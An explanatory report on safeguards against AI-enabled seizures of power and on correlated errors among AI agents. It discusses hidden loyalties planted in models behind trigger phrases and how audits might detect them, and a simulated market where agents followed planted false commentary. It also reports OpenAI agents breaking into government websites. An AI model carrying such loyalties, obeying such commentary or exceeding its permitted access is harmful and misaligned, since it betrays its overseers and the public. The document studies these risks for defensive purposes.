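Most proposals against AI-enabled seizures of power spread authority over AI among people and organisations that no single leader controls.

Dividing control could make abuse less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person can authorise the use of a powerful model without its safeguards, and there is a 10% chance that someone bribes, threatens or persuades that person into abusing it. If five people hold keys instead, three of them must agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of giving in, the chance that at least three give in is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%.

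Almost all of that gain depends on the five keyholders deciding independently. If they owe their jobs to the same chief executive and give in together, the chance of abuse is 10% again. Even if only half of each person's 10% comes from a pressure that moves all five at once, the chance is about 5%, and adding more keyholders of the same kind would barely lower it.

Requiring all five to agree would cut the chance of abuse to 1 in 100,000 if they acted independently. But if each also had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing or being unreachable in an emergency, a legitimate request would fail 41% of the time. If only three of the five had to agree, it would fail about 0.9% of the time.

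### Rules for the people in charge

Forethought, whose report set out the three routes to a coup, wants developers to put rules against helping with one in their model specifications, which describe how they intend a model to behave, and in the contracts under which governments use their models. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law, and would require systems that help build other AI to refuse to plant hidden loyalties or get around security. They mainly address the openly loyal workforce.

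A duty to follow the law leaves the AI to judge what is legal, which many commanders would not accept. Forethought also proposes that nobody should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, a limit that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment of the law. If an army has 10,000 drones and no officer can command more than 500, a coup that requires 3,000 drones would need at least six officers. The president could still order all six to act, but each could refuse. The limit is hard to set because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

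Forethought also wants security that holds against a company's senior executives, because an executive could demand a version without these rules. The company's servers could, for example, run an unrestricted version only after several people had signed the request, and keep a record of each use. Some of those people would have to work outside the company so that the chief executive couldn't dismiss them all.

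### Looking for hidden loyalties

Testing a model's behaviour may not reveal a hidden loyalty, because the model can behave well until a trigger appears. For example, a model might serve the chief executive only after reading a particular six-word phrase. With 10,000 common words to choose from, there are 10²⁴ possible phrases, far too many for an auditor to try. Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data and training code as well as the model. The examples someone used to teach the model to react to the phrase may still be in the data.

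Auditing an AI system for hidden loyalties becomes harder as AI writes more of the data and code. People can't read it all without help from AI, and the company's own AI may share the loyalty it is supposed to find. Auditors would need a capable model from another developer, and would need to start before the company hands most of its research to its own systems. After several generations of models, the records of the original tampering might no longer exist.

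### Several suppliers and wider access

Audits will miss some loyalties, so Forethought also wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A loyalty planted at an army's only supplier would reach the entire army, but if three companies each supplied a third, the forces using the other two companies' systems could resist. The army would then need three sets of maintenance and training, and the systems may work together badly. Splitting the supply also gives little protection if all three companies started from the same underlying model.

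The proposed remedy for exclusive access to the best models is to give more groups access to them. A president's advisers, for example, could use such a model to search for weaknesses in the constitution's safeguards. If the legislature, the courts and the opposition had an equally good model, they could find the same weaknesses and fix them.

The objection is that wider access also spreads dangerous capabilities. Suppose each organisation with access has an independent 1% chance per year of letting a criminal copy or misuse the model. The chance of at least one such failure in a given year is 18% with 20 organisations and 78% with 150. Adding organisations makes abuse less likely if several of them must cooperate to commit it, but more likely if any one of them could do the harm alone.

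Both sides can therefore be right about different capabilities. Legal analysis and political strategy are fairly safe to share, because one dishonest user gains little when everyone else has the same help. Sharing instructions for making a virus is more dangerous, because having them wouldn't enable defenders to undo an outbreak. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping the model on its own servers and filtering users' requests, as Anthropic does with the public version of Mythos. But then the developer, or a government that gives it orders, can cut off the people who were supposed to act as a check.

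### The White House accord

American AI companies have promised to put some of these safeguards in place. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord and circulated it before the lunch where the others agreed to it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft were also at the lunch, but neither company signed.

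The text fits on a page and describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
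3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

No outside body enforces the accord. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Görgen, a critic of the arrangement, points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026) that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for breaking the accord but didn't name any.

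Trump also suggested a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. It has treated broken privacy promises as deception and could in principle treat broken safety promises the same way.

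The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on December 3. Each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

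The four layers are far from being four independent keyholders. The company employs the first two groups and hires the third, and its shareholders elect the directors. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace a director who objected.

The auditor's task is also too narrow to catch a leader who abuses AI. Under the accord text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, auditors assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". If an executive intended the controls to ignore a hidden loyalty, the controls would pass the audit. The accord does not name the use of AI to gain political power as a danger.

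Outside checks can still be very useful against accidents. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission months before. The company hadn't noticed; Görgen writes that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. OpenAI also learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on September 10. An auditor who reports only to OpenAI's board might have found the US intrusions sooner, but could not have made the company disclose the Australian one.

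### Evaluators inside companies and power over training

The American government can already review some models before release. In May 2026 several developers agreed to give early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and an executive order later made such reviews a formal option, according to the consultancy EY. But a review before release comes too late if an executive abuses the model inside the company first.

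Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outsiders involved earlier. The legislation he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would require the leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

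Evaluators working inside the laboratory could notice things that a company would leave out of a report, such as a model that only three executives are allowed to use. The wait would give them time to examine a model before it could pass a hidden loyalty to its successor, and would also slow a company that was pulling away from its rivals. Anthropic is trying a much shorter version and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

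David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He means that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, since permission to train works much like a licence, which favours companies that can afford it. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

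Leading companies have also been helping to write the rules. The day before he signed the accord, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that companies that kept quiet about their own incidents should not write the rules for reporting them.

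But Amodei's waiting period would hold back the leaders most. A company that is two months behind could catch up while the leader waits, and one that trains only small models might never have to wait. Lawmakers could exempt small developers from the other duties too, though an exemption based on spending would also exempt a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. Whether the plan entrenches the leaders depends more on these details than on who suggested it.

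An American law would leave foreign rivals free to go ahead. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies addressed that problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter also matters because these employees could stop an executive's plan by refusing to carry it out. They have more influence while companies still need them to do the research.

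Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that surpasses people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed the bill. The magazine *Reason* objected in a November headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. That month Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

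If everyone obeyed a ban, no one would need to decide who controls such a system. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But a ban goes much further than a slowdown, so the poll does not show that Americans would support one. A secret project in a country that ignored the ban would also have no competitors to keep it in check.

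### AI as a separate holder of power

These proposals divide power over AI among people. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), by contrast, argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems now hold power themselves. They add AI as a fourth actor in society, next to the people, the state and businesses, and propose checks and balances among all four. AI doesn't have to be conscious or have rights to count as an actor in their proposal. A company counts because of what it can do, and they apply the same test to AI systems that screen job applicants, approve loans and carry out trades with little human involvement.

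They first argue that lawmakers fit AI into existing legal categories, each of which leaves a gap. If the law treats AI as a product, regulators check it when it reaches the market, after its designers have made the most important choices. If the law treats it like a social media platform, people have rights over their own data, but nobody has a claim when a system gradually changes what millions of people read. No single regulator can see the whole of a system's influence.

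The three researchers would instead trace how power moves among the four actors. They distinguish economic power, physical power, the authority to make binding decisions, power over what people know, and power over the stories they hear. For example, a government agency might use one AI model to draft its rules on housing benefit, interpret them and decide who qualifies. The agency would formally keep all its authority, and a conventional audit might find that each task meets its accuracy target. Tracing the power would show that a single system now does work that constitutions usually divide. One remedy consistent with this approach would be to give the tasks to models from different suppliers and send appeals to a person.

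The analogy with a constitution fails in one respect. Branches of government check one another because the people in them have their own ambitions and support, but an AI system gets its aims from the company that trains it. Counting the system as a fourth actor may therefore mean counting the company twice. Treating it as an actor could also let a company blame it for a decision its managers made. The framework is better for finding where power has gathered than for deciding who should answer for it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit it to liberal democracies with market economies, which excludes China, where a large share of the most capable open-weight models comes from.

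### When the government holds the keys

Any authority that can block dangerous training can also block a rival's training. A president who controlled it could approve training by a company that built systems loyal to the president and delay training by one that refused. This is a serious objection to giving the power to Trump's task force, which answers directly to him. It also applies to the Sanders and Casar bill, because presidents can dismiss department heads. Companies may not be independent of the president either. In 2025, Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

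Leaving the power with the companies is no safer, since the people most able to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system work there. It would be better to split the power. Evaluators could send the same report to a regulator and to a legislative committee that included the opposition. The regulator could stop a training run for, say, 30 days, but would then have to persuade a court to extend the order. A president who wanted to misuse this system for long would have to win over both the regulator and the court, and the opposition could still read the evidence. Forethought likewise wants technical experts in both the executive and the legislature, because a legislature that can't understand the reports has to rely on the government to interpret them. It opposes merging the leading projects into a single national one unless other dangers make that necessary.

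Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while taking power. It expects some to survive because no leader can remove them alone, and hopes that others will prevent a clear opportunity to take power from arising. Nobody has tested whether the safeguards would work against a real attempt. Powerful people do have a selfish reason to agree to limits now, while none of them knows who will have the strongest AI. That reason will weaken for any company or government that becomes confident of winning.

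## Whether agents built on similar models make the same mistakes

Forethought wants governments to buy AI from several suppliers, but this protects them only if the suppliers' systems fail on different occasions. Similarly, a company that has one agent check another's work, or a saver who asks three chatbots about a share, gains very little from the extra opinions if the systems all make the same mistakes.

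Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. The word comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out every field of the same crop. The worry is that AI agents will make correlated errors, meaning that different agents get the same cases wrong in the same direction.

### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even in normal conditions, although the farming analogy suggests that it does so only when something unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same list, whereas the recruiters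 make separate mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose the firms' hires have these average values (the numbers are invented):

| First firm to hire uses | Second firm to hire uses | Value of first hire | Value of second hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 80 | 70 |
| Recruiter | Algorithm | 80 | 71 |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 82 | 69 |
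| Algorithm | Algorithm | 82 | 67.5 |

Each firm has an even chance of hiring first. If its rival uses a recruiter, a firm can expect 75 from a recruiter and 76.5 from the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, the firm can expect 74.5 from a recruiter and 74.75 from the algorithm. The algorithm is the better choice either way, so both firms adopt it and get 74.75 each, less than the 75 each would have had if both had used recruiters.

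The loss comes from the second hire. When the firms share a list, the second firm always gets the algorithm's second choice, but with separate lists it often gets its own first choice because the first firm hired someone else.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when the first firm ranks less accurately, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left. If both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that both firms would adopt, even though this would leave them worse off in total.

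The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one, sharing an algorithm reduces the value of the firms' hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the value of each firm's hire is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing does no harm. When two firms share an algorithm that is accurate enough, both gain from it.

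In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a limit on the loss in a more general version of the model. Firms that each choose selfishly together get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. They conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". Losing half would still be serious for most firms, but that is the worst case. The limit applies only if every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. An algorithm that consistently underrates some group of people can break that condition, and the loss could then be larger.

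### Why adding agents may not help

Shared errors cause a different problem when a system combines many agents' answers, as a market does when it turns traders' estimates into a price. Suppose N agents each estimate a share's value. Each agent's error has variance v, which measures how widely the error spreads around its average. Any two agents' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

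To find the variance of the group's average, add each agent's own variance to the contribution of each pair, and divide by N². There are N variances of v each. Counting each pair in both directions, there are N(N − 1) pairs, and each contributes rv:

[Nv + N(N − 1)rv] / N² = (1 − r)v/N + rv

The first term shrinks as the group grows, because the agents' separate errors cancel out. The second term doesn't depend on N, so adding agents doesn't reduce it. If v is 100 and r is 0.4, the variance is 6 + 40, or 46, for ten agents and 40.06 for a thousand.

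The effective number is how many fully independent agents the group is worth. The average of n independent agents has a variance of v/n. Setting that equal to the group's variance gives:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2. The equivalent number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so even a million agents would be equivalent to only about 1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

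The formula assumes that all the agents are equally accurate and that their errors are equally correlated. It also leaves out constant errors. If every agent overvalues every share by 5 euros, the correlation doesn't change, but the group's average is still 5 euros too high.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for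 random picks.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when their companies and designs differed.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, using 20 models to rate real CVs against real job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% may not all be error.

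In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a different company's latest model. The latest models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

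These figures may exaggerate how alike the models are, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each model is wrong half the time, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 25% of the questions. If the models have nothing in common except that they find the same questions hard, both are wrong on 41%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.64.

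*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, allowing for question difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. The criticism deserves attention because Raghavan helped develop the 2021 hiring model and Garg worked on the study of 350 models.

But nobody can measure difficulty directly. Jo and colleagues inferred it from which questions the models got wrong, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those seemed uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. On the larger leaderboard, the models also fell into groups that seemed to match their developers, a pattern that difficulty doesn't explain. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture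 on that leaderboard, and that the smaller one can't show whether there is any.

If three agents misprice an unusual bond, a saver who relies on them loses money whether the bond was hard to value or the models were too similar. The cause matters more to someone choosing a remedy, because if the bond was simply hard to value, three human advisers might have got it wrong too.

### Copies of one model and models from rival companies

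*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents bet against one another. In a prediction market, people bet on what is true or what will happen, and the price serves as a forecast. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each started with 100 dollars and bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% one copy achieved alone. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40.

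The same researchers compared four small models from different developers. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

They traced part of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair it is shown. They compared the model Tulu 3 before and after this step and found that the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is much better evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many ways at once. But the step also raised the larger version's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so developers have good reason to keep it.

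The exact correlations may not hold for other uses. Most of the models were small, and the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which the models probably learned from the same web pages.

Larger models from rival companies don't seem much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro gives 1.3. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but excluding the questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlation. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, and the formula doesn't account for this kind of constant error.

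Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between human forecasters. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because questions about uncertain events push up the correlation between any two sensible forecasters' errors. If two people each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical every time, though neither has made a mistake. The human figures don't come from these 568 questions, so this effect may not have raised them as much.

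The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than the models. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they were also moving towards the right answer, which could explain the shift. The test would probably have missed a small effect, and experienced forecasters may be less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

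### A simulated market with good and bad information

If better models share more errors, replacing every agent in a market with a better one could make the market less stable. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

The researchers first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, how volatile the price had been, and analysts' opinions. If a share worth 120 is trading at 100, part of a model's order is due to the gap of 20 and pushes the price towards the true value. The rest is due to other things, such as the trend or the analysts' opinions. The researchers estimated the first part for each model, subtracted it, and measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

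The remainders matched more closely in pairs of more capable models. The researchers measured capability with general tests unrelated to finance. Capability and shared company together explained 48% or 58% of the differences between pairs, depending on the test. Almost all of that came from capability, and sharing a company had no detectable effect. Averaging over any number of such models could cut the variance of the remainders only by about half, roughly the same reduction as averaging over two independent traders.

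Seven models is a small sample for such a conclusion, and the 21 pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in six of them. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so only about three of the pairs can have shared a company. The much larger leaderboard data did show a modest effect of sharing a company. The link with capability is more convincing, because both studies found it.

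Ross and colleagues then built a market in one share, which ran for 100 rounds. The share's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. The traders were AI agents and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. All the agents in a run used the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

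When the agents had sound information, the price tracked the true value more closely as the number of agents grew. Their similarity did no harm because they all pushed the price in the right direction. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, left the largest error because it traded the most cautiously.

In the last experiment, every agent received the same eight pieces of false commentary in every round. The commentary asserted that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. If the true value has just jumped to 120 and the price is still 100, an agent that believes the commentary estimates the value at 92 to 96, so it sells when it should buy. With only AI agents in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction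 42% of the time. With harmless commentary, all three models' orders did so every time.

The experiment shows that agents which normally steady a price can drive it away from the true value when they share false information. It is weaker evidence on whether the models reason alike, because any trader who followed the commentary's instructions would have sold. Nobody in the all-agent market could profit by betting against the agents, as a well-informed investor might in a real market. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and none of the models is among the leading ones of late 2026. The researchers leave open whether the same thing would happen outside finance.

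Evidence from real markets is scarce. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, cites a finding that trading in firms that are hard to assess became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This is consistent with investors starting to rely on the same models, but other things also changed in those years.

### Whether using several providers helps

Mixing models helps more than adding copies of the same one. Two agents that use different models, with a correlation of 0.40, are equivalent to 1.43 independent agents. That is slightly more than ten copies of one model, which have a correlation of 0.68. Ten agents are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones only if all ten use different models. If five use one model and five use another, the average correlation is about 0.52 and the group is equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents.

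An easier way to get some variety is to give copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. When Begin and colleagues did this, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

A vote among different models is often less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 12 models wrote programs to solve 224 problems, and voting brought less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Groups of different models did better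 than groups of copies of one model, but no group beat the best single model.

The correlation between pairs of models' errors can also be a poor guide to how well a group can answer. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In one group, all three are right on one question, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. In another group, all three are wrong on one question, and a different model is wrong on each of the others. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both groups, but the first group has at least one right answer to every question, while the second has none for one of the four. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, argues that buyers should measure how often all their models fail on the same question, because no method of combining answers can have a lower error rate than that.

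Choosing models that write differently makes their majority votes slightly more accurate. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models from 20 providers write by checking how well a computer could compress their answers together. They then picked groups of five that wrote as differently as possible. Majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in equally capable groups. The gain may be small because the models vary little, which the researchers suspect is partly due to similar training data.

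*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) found that teams of models from several companies caught cases that single-company teams missed. On one set of cases, though, the mixed team did no better than a team of OpenAI models, because its Gemini and Claude models sometimes outvoted a correct OpenAI model.

Using different models may matter most when one agent checks another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "monoculture collapse" among six ways a company's own agents can fail together. If a company's purchasing and auditing agents use the same model, both may well accept the same false invoice. Kim and colleagues found this kind of problem when they used models to mark other models' answers. The marking models overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted any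 wrong answer that they would have given too, and they often overrated models from their own company the most. Using a model from another company as the checker is therefore a sensible precaution, although it will still miss some errors.

Using different models can't correct mistakes that come from shared data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by chance in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data can help only with the first kind. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants have an unusual background, and a model rejects them unless its training data include at least one such person. A random sample of 100 qualified people has a 37% chance of including none. If five firms train their models on that same sample, there is a 37% chance that all five reject everyone with that background. If each firm has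 its own sample of 100, the chance is 0.7%. One shared sample of 500 would reduce the chance just as much, so in this example having more data matters more than having different models.

The same limit applies to information agents look up while they work. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic often recommended different brands. But when both left a brand out, the reason was the same 95.1% of the time, most often that neither had found it. A traveller who asks two companies' agents for a hotel may get two different shortlists, but both will leave out a family-run hotel whose rates are in a scanned PDF that neither agent can read.

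## How synchronised actions and shared suppliers turn a fault into a wider failure

Agents that reason quite differently can still fail together. Synchronised automation can cause this, when their owners have given them automatic rules that make them all act at the same moment, such as selling when prices become unstable. A shared supplier can also cause it, because agents that depend on the supplier stop working when it does. Both can happen without AI, and the best records of both come from older software.

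### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) how small faults become large ones. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light kept the operators from working out what was happening. Perrow blamed two properties of such systems. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly sets off the next and leaves no time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if two classes are booked into one room, one can move to another. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will have a serious accident sooner or later, even if everyone is careful. Perrow called such accidents normal because they are inevitable, not because they are common.

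AI agents add to both properties, because an agent that chooses its own tools creates links between services that no designer listed and can act on them within seconds. Perrow also warned that safety devices are extra parts, which can interact with the rest of the system in unexpected ways.

The theory is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and it is easy to find plenty of both in any system that has just failed. Researchers at Berkeley also studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had very few accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled.

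### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4%. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, quoted by TraderPlanet, the company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

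High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their risk, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They also traded heavily with one another. This raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared.

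By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, according to Kirilenko and colleagues' *The Flash Crash*, which cites the same report. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts in under 14 minutes. When it made a sale of similar size within the previous year, the program took account of price and time, and people did some of the trading by hand. Selling the first 75,000 contracts on that occasion took five hours (The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*).

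The trouble spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, which protected each firm but left even fewer buyers. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The index recovered to close 348 points down.

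The exchange objected to the emphasis on one seller, a fund whose orders made up less than a tenth of the trading in that period. That is a good reason not to blame the fund alone, but it doesn't weaken the case that the programs' rules were dangerous in combination, since each program did what its owner intended.

### One faulty file at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends its customers files of rules for spotting new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces how one of these files went wrong:

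1. In February 2024 the company added a new type of rule with 21 fields, but its software supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. The company's tests missed the mismatch, partly because the 21st field in the test rules accepted anything, so the software never looked for a 21st value.
3. On July 19 the company sent out a file with a rule that did use the 21st field. An automatic check passed it, because the check also assumed that there were 21 values.
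4. The software on customers' computers tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's faulty update file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It crashed about 8.5 million computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD* lists airlines, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets among those affected. The damage was widespread because large organisations that many people depend on had bought the same product.

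CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages. If it had started with 1% of those computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone stopped the release. The company has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when they receive such files. With security software, though, staging means that the last customers to receive a file wait longer for protection against a new attack.

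### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Many AI services run on computers rented from a few cloud companies, so a fault at one company can stop agents whose own software is working. Amazon's cloud business had such a fault in its Northern Virginia data centres on the night of October 19, 2025, and published a detailed account of it.

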